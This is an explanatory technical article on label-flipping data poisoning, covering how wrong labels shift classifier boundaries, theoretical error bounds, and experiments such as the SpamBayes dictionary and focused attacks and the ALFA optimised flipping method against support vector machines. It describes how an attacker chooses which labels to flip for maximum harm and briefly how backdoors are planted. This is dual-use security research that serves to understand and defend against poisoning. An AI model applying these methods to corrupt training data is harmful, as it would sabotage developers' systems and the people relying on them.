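# Label-flipping attacks on training data: how wrong labels corrupt classifiers and why data checks miss them

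## How a wrong label changes what a classifier learns

In a label-flipping attack, someone changes the labels, or answers, attached to a machine-learning system's training examples but leaves the examples themselves alone. The labels might be "spam" and "not spam" for emails, or "malicious" and "harmless" for computer programs. Label flipping is one kind of data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from so that the model later makes mistakes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines label flipping in its glossary as data poisoning in which "an adversary is restricted to changing the training labels".

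### Training examples, labels and tests

Hand-written rules for recognising spam tend to break as spam changes. The usual alternative is supervised learning, in which a developer collects a training set, a large number of emails each labelled with the answer the program should learn to give. A learning algorithm uses the set to produce a classifier, which assigns each new email to one of a fixed list of classes. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call the labels a "supervision signal" in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The algorithm has no other evidence of the right answer, so it learns from a wrong label in the same way as from a correct one.

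Classifiers work on features, measurable properties of an input such as the words in an email or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each example is like a point on a map, with similar examples close together. The classifier draws a line across the map, called the decision boundary, and assigns a different class to each side. Training places the line so that most examples fall on the side that matches their labels. If a spam email is wrongly labeled "legitimate", its point still lies among the other spam, and many algorithms shift or bend the line to fit the wrong label.

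How far the line moves depends on the algorithm. In a support vector machine, only the examples nearest the line, called support vectors, determine its position. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes a 2011 attack that flips the labels of examples that are not support vectors, because the wrong labels are likely to turn them into support vectors that affect the line's position.

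To test a classifier, the developer keeps some labelled examples out of training and compares the classifier's answers with their labels. This is a held-out test, and the share of matching answers is the accuracy. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test examples with correct labels. If the same people labelled the training and test examples, the test labels may contain the same flips. Accuracy is also an average, so it can be high even when the classifier fails completely on a rare class. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 concern a pie company. A program that always answers "not about pie" would be 99.99% accurate but find none of the 100.

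### One word in a spam filter

The effect of a flip is easiest to follow in a naive Bayes filter, because training one consists of counting words. For each word, the filter divides its frequency in spam by its frequency in legitimate mail. To judge a new message, it multiplies the ratios for the message's words by the ratio of spam to legitimate messages in the training set, and labels the message spam if the product is above 1. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class. The standard version, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, measures frequency as a word's share of all the words in a class. The example below uses the share of messages that contain the word, and leaves out smoothing, a small addition to every count that prevents zeros.

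Suppose a training set has 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages. The word "invoice" appears in 40 of the spam messages and 5 of the legitimate ones, so it is 8 times as common in spam. Someone then relabels 30 spam messages as legitimate. If they pick the messages at random, about 12 will contain "invoice", since 40% of the spam does. If they pick only messages that contain the word, all 30 will.

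| | Correct labels | 30 random spam labels flipped (expected) | 30 "invoice" spam labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled spam | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| ...with "invoice" | 40 (40%) | 28 (40%) | 10 (14.3%) |
| Messages labelled legitimate | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| ...with "invoice" | 5 (5%) | 17 (13.1%) | 35 (26.9%) |
| How many times as common in spam | 8 | about 3.1 | about 0.53 |
| Chance of spam, judged by this word alone | 89% | 62% | 22% |

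After the random flips, the classifier still treats "invoice" as evidence of spam, but as weaker evidence. The chosen flips make it treat the word as evidence that a message is legitimate. Each attacker changed 30 of the 200 labels and left 70 messages labelled spam and 130 labelled legitimate, so counting the labels in each class could not distinguish the two attacks.

The gap arises because a chosen flip always moves one "invoice" message from the spam count to the legitimate count, while a random flip does so only 40% of the time and otherwise just changes the sizes of the two classes. Twenty-three chosen flips push the ratio below 1. No number of random flips of spam labels can be expected to do that, because the spam that keeps its label still has the word in 40% of messages, while the share among messages labeled legitimate can rise no higher than 45 in 200, or 22.5%. Random flips still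 damage the filter, because they make legitimate mail look more common overall. With that effect included, a message judged by "invoice" alone would pass as legitimate after about 44 random flips, or after 18 chosen ones.

So the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows which labels are wrong. *PoiCGAN* (2026), a paper on poisoning in systems that many parties train together, notes that the results of label flipping are often inconsistent and depend heavily on the flipping scheme. Two schemes that flip the same number of labels already differ this much for a single word. A real filter adds up the evidence from many words, and each flipped message also moves all of its other words to the wrong class.

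### What counts as a label flip

An honest label error is a wrong label that nobody intended. In the stored data, it looks exactly like a label that an attacker flipped. The pattern of wrong labels may differ, since an attacker can concentrate them where they do the most harm. But honest errors also cluster where cases are ambiguous or instructions are badly written, so a cluster alone does not prove an attack.

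Other kinds of poisoning leave the labels unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker modifies the label, the input, or both. Attacks that modify only the input are often called "clean-label". *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one version for images. The attacker alters a picture slightly, so that a person rechecking its label would still find it correct, but the model's internal representation of the picture moves close to that of a different picture, the target. Training then teaches the model to put pictures with similar representations, including the target, in the wrong class.

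An attacker can even poison training data by adding new examples with accurate labels. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. According to NIST, the hostile emails were spam, labelled as spam, and contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. This is nearly the reverse of a label flip, because the attacker writes the example but cannot choose its label.

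A backdoor is a rule that a model has learned without its developer's knowledge, which makes it give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method. The attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger, labels them all as a chosen class, and later puts the same trigger into any input the model should get wrong. This normally changes both inputs and labels, though a few attacks plant a backdoor by flipping labels alone. An attack can therefore be both a label flip, which is a method, and a backdoor, which is a result.

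NIST uses "label flipping" more broadly in the body of the document than in its glossary, to include attacks that insert new examples with wrong labels. The difference matters when checking data, because an attacker who inserts an example also chooses its content, while one who can only flip labels must use existing examples.

### Describing an attacker

A claim about label flipping means little unless it describes the attacker. The most important details are which labels the attacker can reach, what they know, how many labels they can change (the flip budget), and what they want.

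El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, distinguish an attacker's reach from the flip budget. They write *k* for the share of the training data whose labels the attacker can reach and *b* for the share of those labels that the attacker may change, so the flip budget, as a share of all the data, is *k* × *b*. An attacker who reaches half the data and changes a tenth of those labels flips 5% of all labels, as does one who reaches 5% of the data and changes every label in it. They found that at equal budgets, wider reach can do more damage than a higher rate of flipping. The spam example suggests why. An attacker who could reach only 30 spam messages, picked at random, would find "invoice" in about 12 of them and could do no better than the middle column of the table. With access to all 100, an attacker could use the same 30 flips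 to produce the last column.

The more attackers know about the system, the better they can choose which labels to flip. Security researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, black-box attackers, who know almost nothing, and gray-box attackers, who fall in between. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, random flipping needs only the training data, while optimised flipping needs access to the model and the training procedure. That division is a little too sharp, because the "invoice" attacker only needs to read the messages and guess that the filter counts words.

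El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study a nearly white-box attacker. Many workers contribute labelled examples, and at each step the system averages the corrections those examples imply and adjusts the model slightly. The attacker is one of the workers and can inspect the model at every step. For each example it can alter, the attacker calculates how far a flip would turn the next adjustment from the direction it would take without the attack, then flips the highest-scoring examples until the budget runs out. They prove that this is the best choice for a single step, though not necessarily for a whole training run. In their experiments it did much more harm than random flips at the same budget, and changing 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. Assuming that the attacker can see the whole model is generous. For attackers who can't, they suggest training a stand-in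 model on whatever data is available and using it to choose the flips.

An indiscriminate attack is meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. Security texts often call it an availability attack because it makes the system useless to everyone. The loss of accuracy tends to be noticeable. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped up to 20% of the labels in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression, a simple classifier with a straight boundary, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points.

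A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on chosen inputs or on one class without affecting the rest. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) flipped 48 "truck" labels to "car", 0.5% of the training labels for a vehicle classifier. The trained model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars (the attack success rate), while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The paper explains the stable accuracy by noting that misclassifying an entire class can lower accuracy by at most that class's share of the data. Trucks made up about 3%, so the drop could hardly exceed 3 points, which the paper puts within the normal variation between training runs. Still, accuracy should have dropped somewhat if the clean model had recognised most trucks, so it may already have been mistaking many of them for something other than cars.

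The 0.5% also understates the attack. By the paper's figures, the training data contained roughly 290 trucks, so the attacker relabelled about one in six. A share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of an attack on a small part of it. NIST describes attacks on subpopulations (groups of examples that share some features) in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the group, not the dataset.

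*PoiCGAN* argues that label flipping makes a poisoned model behave in obviously abnormal ways. The digit example fits this claim better than the truck example does. NIST considers flipping so effective for targeted attacks that researchers studying targeted poisoning mostly focus on the harder case, in which the attacker cannot change the labels.

The most careful papers describe the defender as well as the attacker. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the attacker supplies only the labels, changes 1,500 of the 50,000, and can train their own models on the same images. The defender sees the images and labels but has no separate set of checked examples and no sign of an attack.

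### Where labels come from, and where they can change

Cinà and colleagues point out that many organisations cannot afford to gather and label data themselves, so they take it from outside sources they have no particular reason to trust.

Some labels come from paid annotators, who typically receive a fixed set of images or texts and a short list of permitted answers. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe this as a realistic setting for their attack, since these annotators control only the labels. Other labels come from users who press a "report spam" button or rate an answer. Goldblum and colleagues note that spam filters and chatbots accept data directly from outsiders, and that in federated learning, where a model trains on many people's devices, each user fully controls the labels on their own device.

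Software can supply labels too. In malware detection, antivirus programs often decide which files count as malicious, so the labels are only as accurate as those programs. Increasingly, a model does the labelling. In semi-supervised learning, for instance, people label a small part of the data, and the model's own guesses may serve as labels for the rest. NIST reports attacks on such methods in which the adversary alters only unlabelled examples. An attacker who can influence the labelling model can therefore cause wrong labels without editing any labels directly.

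A label can also change after someone has assigned it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, divides the life of an AI system into six stages: planning, collecting and processing data, building the model, verifying it, deploying it, and operating it. It lists maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage except planning. Labelling happens in the second stage, where an annotator, a user or an outside supplier can enter a wrong answer. The labels are then stored in files and databases, where an insider or an intruder can edit them before training. During verification, flipped labels in the held-out test data can hide the damage done by flipped training labels.

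The risk continues after deployment because many systems retrain on user feedback. Under the NSA guidance, developers should verify the model again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, and protect that feedback as strictly as the original training data. In some newer models, a flipped label can take effect without retraining. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines models for spreadsheet-like data that take a set of labelled rows as input each time they make a prediction. An attacker who relabels some of the malicious rows as benign can change the model's predictions immediately.

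## What theory says about the damage wrong labels can do

### Random flips

Consider an ideal classifier, with so much data that it learns exactly how often each label goes with each kind of input. Let p(x) be the chance that an email with features x is really spam. The classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it answers "spam" whenever p(x) is above one half. Now suppose that every label flips with the same probability, η (the Greek letter eta). An email can end up with the label "spam" in two ways. Either it is spam and its label survived, which has probability (1 − η)p(x), or it is legitimate and its label flipped, which has probability η(1 − p(x)). The sum is

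observed chance of "spam" = η + (1 − 2η)p(x)

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives this formula and its main consequence. If p(x) is exactly one half, the observed chance is also one half, whatever η is. As long as η is below one half, the observed chance for every other email stays on the same side of one half as p(x). The best answer for every email therefore doesn't change, even with 40% of the labels wrong.

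Classifiers can tolerate a higher share of wrong labels when there are more classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) puts the limit for K classes at (K − 1)/K, or 90% for the ten digits, if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. With 85% of labels wrong, the correct digit has 15% of the labels and each wrong digit has about 9%. The proof assumes a network that converges on the true label frequencies as the data grows without limit. A real network has a finite training set and may memorise individual wrong labels instead.

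### Flips in one direction

An attacker has no reason to flip both classes equally. Suppose the attacker flips only spam labels, each with probability η. If p(x) is the true probability that message x is spam, the probability that it is labeled spam falls to (1 − η)p(x). A classifier that learns these probabilities and picks the more likely label will choose "spam" only when p(x) is above 1/(2(1 − η)). At η = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

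| True chance of spam | Observed, 20% of all labels flipped | Observed, 20% of spam labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 72% |
| 70% | 62% | 56% |
| 60% | 56% | 48% |
| 55% | 53% | 44% |
| 30% | 38% | 24% |

The errors fall on borderline messages, those with a 50% to 62.5% chance of being spam. The formula also explains why it took about 44 random flips among 100 spam messages to let an "invoice" message through the earlier filter. Such a message had an 89% chance of being spam, and the threshold reaches 89% when η is about 0.44.

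In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues give the threshold for any pair of flip rates as (½ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), where ρ₊ is the share of spam labelled legitimate and ρ₋ is the share of legitimate mail labelled spam. This kind of damage can be repaired because the flips don't change the order of the emails from least to most likely spam. Only the cut-off is wrong, as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains. In the 20% example, a developer who knew the flip rate could restore every answer by lowering the cut-off on the observed chance from 0.5 to 0.4. Natarajan and colleagues get the same effect during training by giving missed spam a weight of 0.6 and false alarms a weight of 0.4. When the rates are unknown, they try several weights and keep the one that works best. On an artificial data set with 40% of the labels flipped, their methods still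 reached over 88% accuracy.

The repair depends on the flips being random within each class. The vehicle classifier's attacker relabelled about one truck in six as a car. If those flips were spread evenly, an ideal classifier choosing between the two would change its prediction only for vehicles with a 50% to 60% chance of being a truck. The real model got almost all trucks wrong, so either its predictions for most of them were already uncertain or its training was far from ideal.

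### Flips concentrated in one place

Suppose fake invoices from one supplier make up 1% of the training data, and all of them are spam. An attacker who relabels just over half of them as "legitimate" changes just over 0.5% of all labels. A classifier that follows the majority label in the group is then wrong about the whole group. If the attacker scattered the same number of flips at random over the data set, about 99.5% of the group's labels would still be correct.

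Ambiguous groups take fewer flips to reverse. If a share p of the group is labelled spam at the start, the attacker has to flip slightly more than (p − ½) times the group's share of the data. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, that is just over 0.3% of all labels when p is 80%, compared with 0.5% when the whole group is labelled spam.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives an example in which fewer than half the labels are wrong on average, yet the rule that best fits them is also wrong. There are two possible inputs, *a* (10% of the data) and *b* (90%), and the correct answer to both is "yes". The labels of *a* flip 60% of the time and those of *b* 48% of the time, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels. The rule "yes to *b*, no to *a*" disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that looks for the best fit will choose it and always get *a* wrong.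 *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) concludes more generally that the harm depends on how the wrong labels are distributed over the inputs.

These calculations assume that the classifier can treat the group separately from the rest of the data. A flexible model with enough examples can do that, but a classifier restricted to a straight boundary may be unable to separate one small group. The flips might then have no effect on its predictions, or they might shift the whole boundary and cause mistakes on nearby examples as well as on the group.

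### How much extra data random flips cost

Random flips cause harm when data is limited, because they shrink the differences the learner has to detect. Angluin and Laird calculated how many extra examples make up for this. They assume a list of N candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and labels that flip independently at a rate η below one half. Their learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

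The correct rule disagrees with a label only when that label has flipped, so its long-run rate of disagreement is η. A rule that gives the wrong answer on a share d of inputs disagrees at the rate η + d(1 − 2η). Any rule whose error exceeds ε is therefore behind the correct one by at least ε(1 − 2η), and with enough examples the gap will show. If δ is the acceptable chance of failure and η_b is an upper limit on the flip rate, a sufficient number of examples is

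m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

They illustrate this with a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers and wants to be 98% sure of ending up with a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. With a million candidate rules and no wrong labels, 89 travellers would be enough. The formula gives about 2,600 travellers if up to 20% of the labels flip, 23,000 at 40%, and 92,000 at 45%. It is a loose upper bound that gives 921 even without noise, so comparing the noisy cases with each other is more informative than comparing them with 89. The official does not need to know the flip rate in advance, because the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels is a good estimate of it.

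The theorem doesn't address how hard it is to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird prove that this problem is NP-complete even for rules as simple as "all of these features are present", so no known method is fast in every case. But for one broad family of logical rules, they give a fast algorithm that avoids this search by testing small pieces of the rule separately.

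### When an adversary chooses the errors

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li study a much harsher model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. With probability η, an adversary who knows the true rule and the learning algorithm's internal state replaces an example with anything they choose. Kearns and Li prove that no algorithm, however much data or computing power it has, can guarantee an error below ε unless the rate of bad examples is below ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, that means less than about 9% bad examples, whereas the limit for random flips is just under 50%.

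This limit does not apply directly to label flipping, because its proof relies on an adversary who can change the inputs as well as the labels, and can even submit inputs that would never occur naturally. The proof also requires the algorithm to succeed on every possible distribution of inputs, while a real spam filter only has to work on the mail it receives.

Another of Kearns and Li's results covers wrong labels alone. It applies to algorithms that learn from examples of one class only, such as known spam. For rules of the form "all of these n features are present" and a target error of ε, such an algorithm can tolerate only an error rate below ε/(n − 1) in its training data, even when the errors are random mislabellings. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is about 0.1%. With examples of both classes, an algorithm can tolerate random flips at a rate of almost one half.

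### Why no learner can beat a well-chosen attack

A firm limit also applies when the attacker can change only labels. The argument goes back to *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) refines it. Here is the argument for a flip budget of 5%.

1. Take two rules that agree on everything except one group of emails, which makes up 10% of the data. One rule calls the whole group spam and the other calls it legitimate. The developer does not know which rule is true.
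2. The attacker picks half of the group at random and flips those labels, which is 5% of all labels.
3. If the first rule is true, the group's labels were all "spam" and are now half and half. If the second is true, they were all "legitimate" and are now also half and half. The remaining labels are correct and identical in both cases.
4. The data therefore look the same whichever rule is true, so any learner will produce the same classifier, however many examples it has.
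5. Each answer that this classifier gives for the group is wrong under one of the two rules. Its errors under the two rules add up to 10% of all emails, so under at least one of them its error is 5% or more.

In general, if two possible truths differ on a share 2η of the data, an attacker with budget η can force an error of at least η. If the disputed data is a single form letter sent thousands of times, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input gets every copy right or every copy wrong, so its error can be 2η. A classifier that tosses a coin for that letter has an error of η under either rule. Blanc proves that a learner that can randomise its answers can always get close to η, given enough data and a class of rules with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. Randomness is necessary only when some inputs are heavily repeated.

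The damage has an upper limit too. After the attack, the true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels. The rule with the fewest disagreements disagrees with at most that share, so the two rules can differ on at most 2η of the data, apart from sampling error. An attacker who flips 5% of the labels can therefore lower an ideal learner's accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. The fake-invoice attack reaches this limit, since flipping just over 0.5% of the labels produces an error of 1%. That is a small overall error rate, but it includes every fake invoice. The guarantee also depends on finding the rule with the fewest disagreements, a problem Angluin and Laird identified as intractable.

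Step 3 matters most for anyone checking the data. An auditor could notice that a tenth of the emails have labels that look like coin tosses, but could not tell from the data alone which half of those labels is wrong, or whether the emails are simply ambiguous. Independently checking a few of those labels would settle the matter. So would prior knowledge that excluded one of the two rules, which developers often have. The theorem covers only cases in which both rules remain possible.

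### Choosing the examples and the target

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, 2025) ask how much an attacker gains by choosing which examples to corrupt. They compare an attacker who controls a random share of the examples with one who sees the whole data set first and then chooses the same share. Both can change inputs as well as labels. The choice makes little difference to what algorithms can learn in a reasonable time if they must work on every distribution of inputs. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap between the two attackers can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a fast algorithm can solve some problems against the first attacker, but no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on them against the second, who has only a hundredth of the first's budget. This result points in the same direction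 as El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's finding that wider reach does more harm at an equal budget. However, the problems in the proof are built from cryptographic functions and don't resemble spam filtering.

The limit of 2η is also an average over all inputs, so it doesn't bound the error on a single input that the attacker targets. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) finds that the best possible learner has an extra error of about √(dη) on the targeted input, where d is the VC dimension and η the share of the training data that the attacker can corrupt. Constants and logarithmic factors aside, d = 10 and η = 0.1% give an extra error of about 10%. Because of the square root, cutting η to a hundredth cuts the extra error only to a tenth. These rates require a randomised learner, because an attacker who corrupts a small share of the data can drive a deterministic learner's error close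 to 100%. To guarantee a particular prediction, a developer needs a certificate, which the section on training methods covers.

### Standard learners that fail under random flips

Angluin and Laird's learner gives every disagreement with a label the same weight. Most practical algorithms instead minimise a smooth penalty, which is far easier to compute and grows with the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that using such a penalty can ruin a classifier even when the flips are random and rare.

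They study boosting, a family of methods that combine many weak rules into a weighted vote. AdaBoost is the best known. The vote gives each input a score, whose sign is the answer and whose size is the confidence. The penalties are convex, meaning that as the score moves further to the wrong side of the label, the penalty keeps rising at least as steeply as before.

The counterexample has four training examples, each with two numerical features. The correct label for all four is "yes", and γ is a small positive number.

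- One example is at (1, 0). They call it the "large margin" example.
- Two identical examples are at (γ, −γ). These are the "penalizers".
- One example, the "puller", is at (γ, 5γ).

The classifier scores each example as w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second. A vote that uses only the first feature classifies all four examples correctly. The penalizers' score is γ(w₁ − w₂), so the classifier misclassifies them when w₂ is larger than w₁.

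Now flip each label with probability η. Some copies of the large-margin example will be labelled "no", and a large w₁ incurs a heavy penalty on those copies, which keeps w₁ small. The other three examples then have scores close to zero. Increasing w₂ raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers that of each penalizer, so the total penalty falls as w₂ grows, and it goes on falling well after w₂ has overtaken w₁. With the logistic penalty, ln(1 + e^(−s)) for a score of s in the label's favour, a flip rate of 10% and γ = 0.01, the minimum is at about w₁ = 2.3 and w₂ = 18.8. The classifier gets both penalizers wrong, an error of 50%, although 90% of the training labels are correct. (It cannot simply answer "yes" every time, because the vote has no constant term. Adding a mirror image of each example with the answer "no" would rule out that escape anyway.)

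More data would not help, because the rule that minimizes the penalty is wrong. Minimizing the number of disagreements with the labels would have worked, since the correct rule disagrees with only 10% of them. Long and Servedio prove that for every convex penalty of this kind, and every flip rate between zero and one half, some value of γ produces the failure. Two common safeguards, stopping the training early and limiting the total size of the weights, do not prevent it.

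The theorem shows that such data sets exist, not that they are common, and γ has to be chosen to suit the penalty and the flip rate. The result also depends on the classifier being a weighted sum. Long and Servedio point out that boosting algorithms that instead arrange the weak rules in a branching flowchart do tolerate random flips. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) attribute the failure entirely to the restriction to linear separators, not to the penalty or the algorithm. Long and Servedio had made the related observation that if the score could be any function of the input, an algorithm could give every answer with equally low confidence, and then no single error would incur an especially large penalty.

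A more flexible model can thus avoid this failure. But it can also fit a small group of examples separately from the rest, which the fake-invoice attack relies on. Theory does not settle which effect is larger for a given model and data set, so researchers have to measure it.

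## Experiments on spam filters and other simple classifiers

### SpamBayes

Some of the earliest measurements come from spam filtering. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008).

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. If a share *s* of the spam and a share *h* of the legitimate mail contain the word, its score is *s*/(*s* + *h*), apart from a small adjustment that matters mostly for rare words. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 words in a message, ignoring any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It marks the message as spam if the combined score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise. In the earlier example, "invoice" starts with a score of 0.89. Thirty random flips of spam labels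 would lower that to 0.75, and thirty chosen flips would lower it to 0.35, so the filter would treat the word as evidence that a message is legitimate.

The Berkeley group's two main attacks, however, don't flip any labels. The first, called the dictionary attack, fills spam with ordinary words, as described earlier. The researchers took 10,000 messages, half spam, from a public collection of about 92,000 emails. They then added 101 attack emails, each listing the 90,000 most common words in a sample of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The attack emails made up 1% of the training set, and the resulting filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

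So few emails can have a large effect because most words are rare. Suppose a word appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages, which gives it a score of 0.2. After 101 attack emails, it appears in 106 spam messages and its score is 0.84. However, the 1% figure understates the attacker's effort. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

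The focused attack aims to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words in it and sends spam that contains them. The researchers added 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000, which is 6% (the paper misprints it as 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 targeted emails.

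In both attacks, the hostile emails are correctly labeled as spam in the training set, so rechecking the labels would not reveal the attacks. A later book chapter on these experiments, *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), notes that a person unaware of the attack would probably label the emails the same way.

Nelson's (2010) dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, added a third attack, which does rely on false labels. In this "pseudospam" attack, the filter trains on the attacker's emails as legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled less than 10% of the training data made the victim see almost 90% of the targeted spam. Such false labels can arise without anyone breaking into a database, because many users train the filter on its own past decisions and correct only the mistakes they notice. A hostile message that gets through uncorrected becomes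 an example of legitimate mail. The attack is a label flip only in NIST's broader sense, because the attacker writes the message as well as getting it mislabelled.

The Berkeley group also tested a defence that measures the harm each message does. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compares the results on 50 others. On average, every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two caught every dictionary email without a false alarm, though this was a preliminary test with only 120 ordinary spam messages. The defence could not detect the focused attack, which harms the filtering of an email that has not yet arrived and so may not show up in any test on existing mail. A targeted label flip could go undetected for the same reason.

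### Random and chosen flips against support vector machines

From 2011 to 2015, several overlapping groups of researchers studied label flipping itself by attacking support vector machines, then among the most widely used classifiers. Their results on these particular models are now mainly of historical interest, but later papers still use their methods and compare new attacks with theirs.

A support vector machine is trained to find a boundary that leaves a wide gap between two classes. Since real data rarely separate cleanly, it allows some examples inside the gap or on the wrong side but penalizes them. The penalty for an example is max(0, 1 − *y* *f*(*x*)), where *y* is its label, +1 or −1, and *f*(*x*) is the classifier's score, whose sign gives the predicted class. Flipping the label of a borderline example with a score of 0.1 raises the penalty from 0.9 to 1.1, while doing the same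 to an easy example with a score of 5 raises it from 0 to 6. Wrong labels on easy examples therefore have more influence on the boundary. The boundary is straight in the basic version but can curve with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares each input with nearby training examples.

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert a support vector machine. Their attack, mentioned earlier, favours flipping the labels of examples that the clean classifier gets right with confidence. It also draws a second boundary at random and favours examples that this boundary classifies correctly. Once flipped, these labels all disagree with the random boundary, so they tend to push the classifier's real boundary in one direction, whereas the effects of purely random flips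 largely cancel out. The method repeats this with new random boundaries and keeps the most damaging set of flips.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, turned the choice of flips into an optimisation problem. Let *z* be the list of training labels after the attack, *f_z* the classifier that results from training on them, *V* the penalty for a wrong answer and *L* the flip budget. With every flip costing the same, as in their experiments, the attacker's problem is

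maximise over *z*: Σ *V*(*y*, *f_z*(*x*)), summed over the test examples (*x*, *y*)

subject to: *z* differs from the correct labels in at most *L* places

The attacker wants the set of label flips, within budget, that makes the resulting classifier do worst on new data. Solving this exactly is impractical because each candidate set requires training a new classifier, and there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. The researchers gave up on an exhaustive search after a month. Their approximation, ALFA, looks for labels that strongly disagree with the clean classifier's predictions but that a retrained classifier could fit well. It alternates between choosing labels and retraining, and takes about three seconds on 300 examples.

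The experiment compared ALFA with three simpler strategies on ten data sets by how many labels each strategy had to flip before the classifier did no better than guessing. The table gives averages over the data sets, each of which had 200 training examples.

| Which labels the attacker flips | Straight boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Those nearest the boundary | 71% | 63% |
| Random ones | 42% | 27% |
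| Those furthest from the boundary | 28% | 17% |
| ALFA's choice | 27% | 11% |

Carefully choosing which labels to flip reduced the number of flips needed by about a third for straight boundaries and by more than half for curved ones. For straight boundaries, though, optimising the choice worked almost no better than simply flipping the easiest examples. Flipping the most doubtful cases, which is roughly what a careless labeller does, was the least effective attack.

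Xiao and colleagues also attacked the corrected support vector machine that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had proposed as a defence. It withstood random flips but still performed badly under ALFA, so passing a test with random wrong labels is weak evidence that a classifier is safe from an attacker.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. On one data set with only 100 training examples, randomly flipping 2.5% of the labels, or two or three examples, was enough to reduce the classifier with a curved boundary to guessing, so it was probably not much better than guessing to begin with. For curved boundaries, the average share of labels ALFA had to flip to reduce the classifier to guessing rose from 8% with 100 training examples to 11% with 200 and nearly 13% with 300. These experiments can't show how far that trend continues for a system trained on millions of examples.

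Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) ran a more careful comparison in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. They used 500 examples from each of five data sets and chose each classifier's settings by cross-validation (trying several settings and keeping those that work best on data held out from training). When 20% of the labels were wrong, optimised attacks brought the error close to 50% on most of the data sets, while the simple strategies barely reached 30%. Flipping the easiest examples still worked fairly well against classifiers with straight boundaries but had little effect on those with curved ones, unlike in the 2012 experiments. The better-chosen settings and larger training sets may explain the difference.

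Their most effective attack builds up groups of flips that do more harm together. On artificial data with a curved boundary, flipping 10% of the labels this way raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%, while the best of ten random attempts reached 5.9%. The increase of about 19 points is close to the theoretical maximum of 20 points that an ideal learner can lose when 10% of the labels are flipped.

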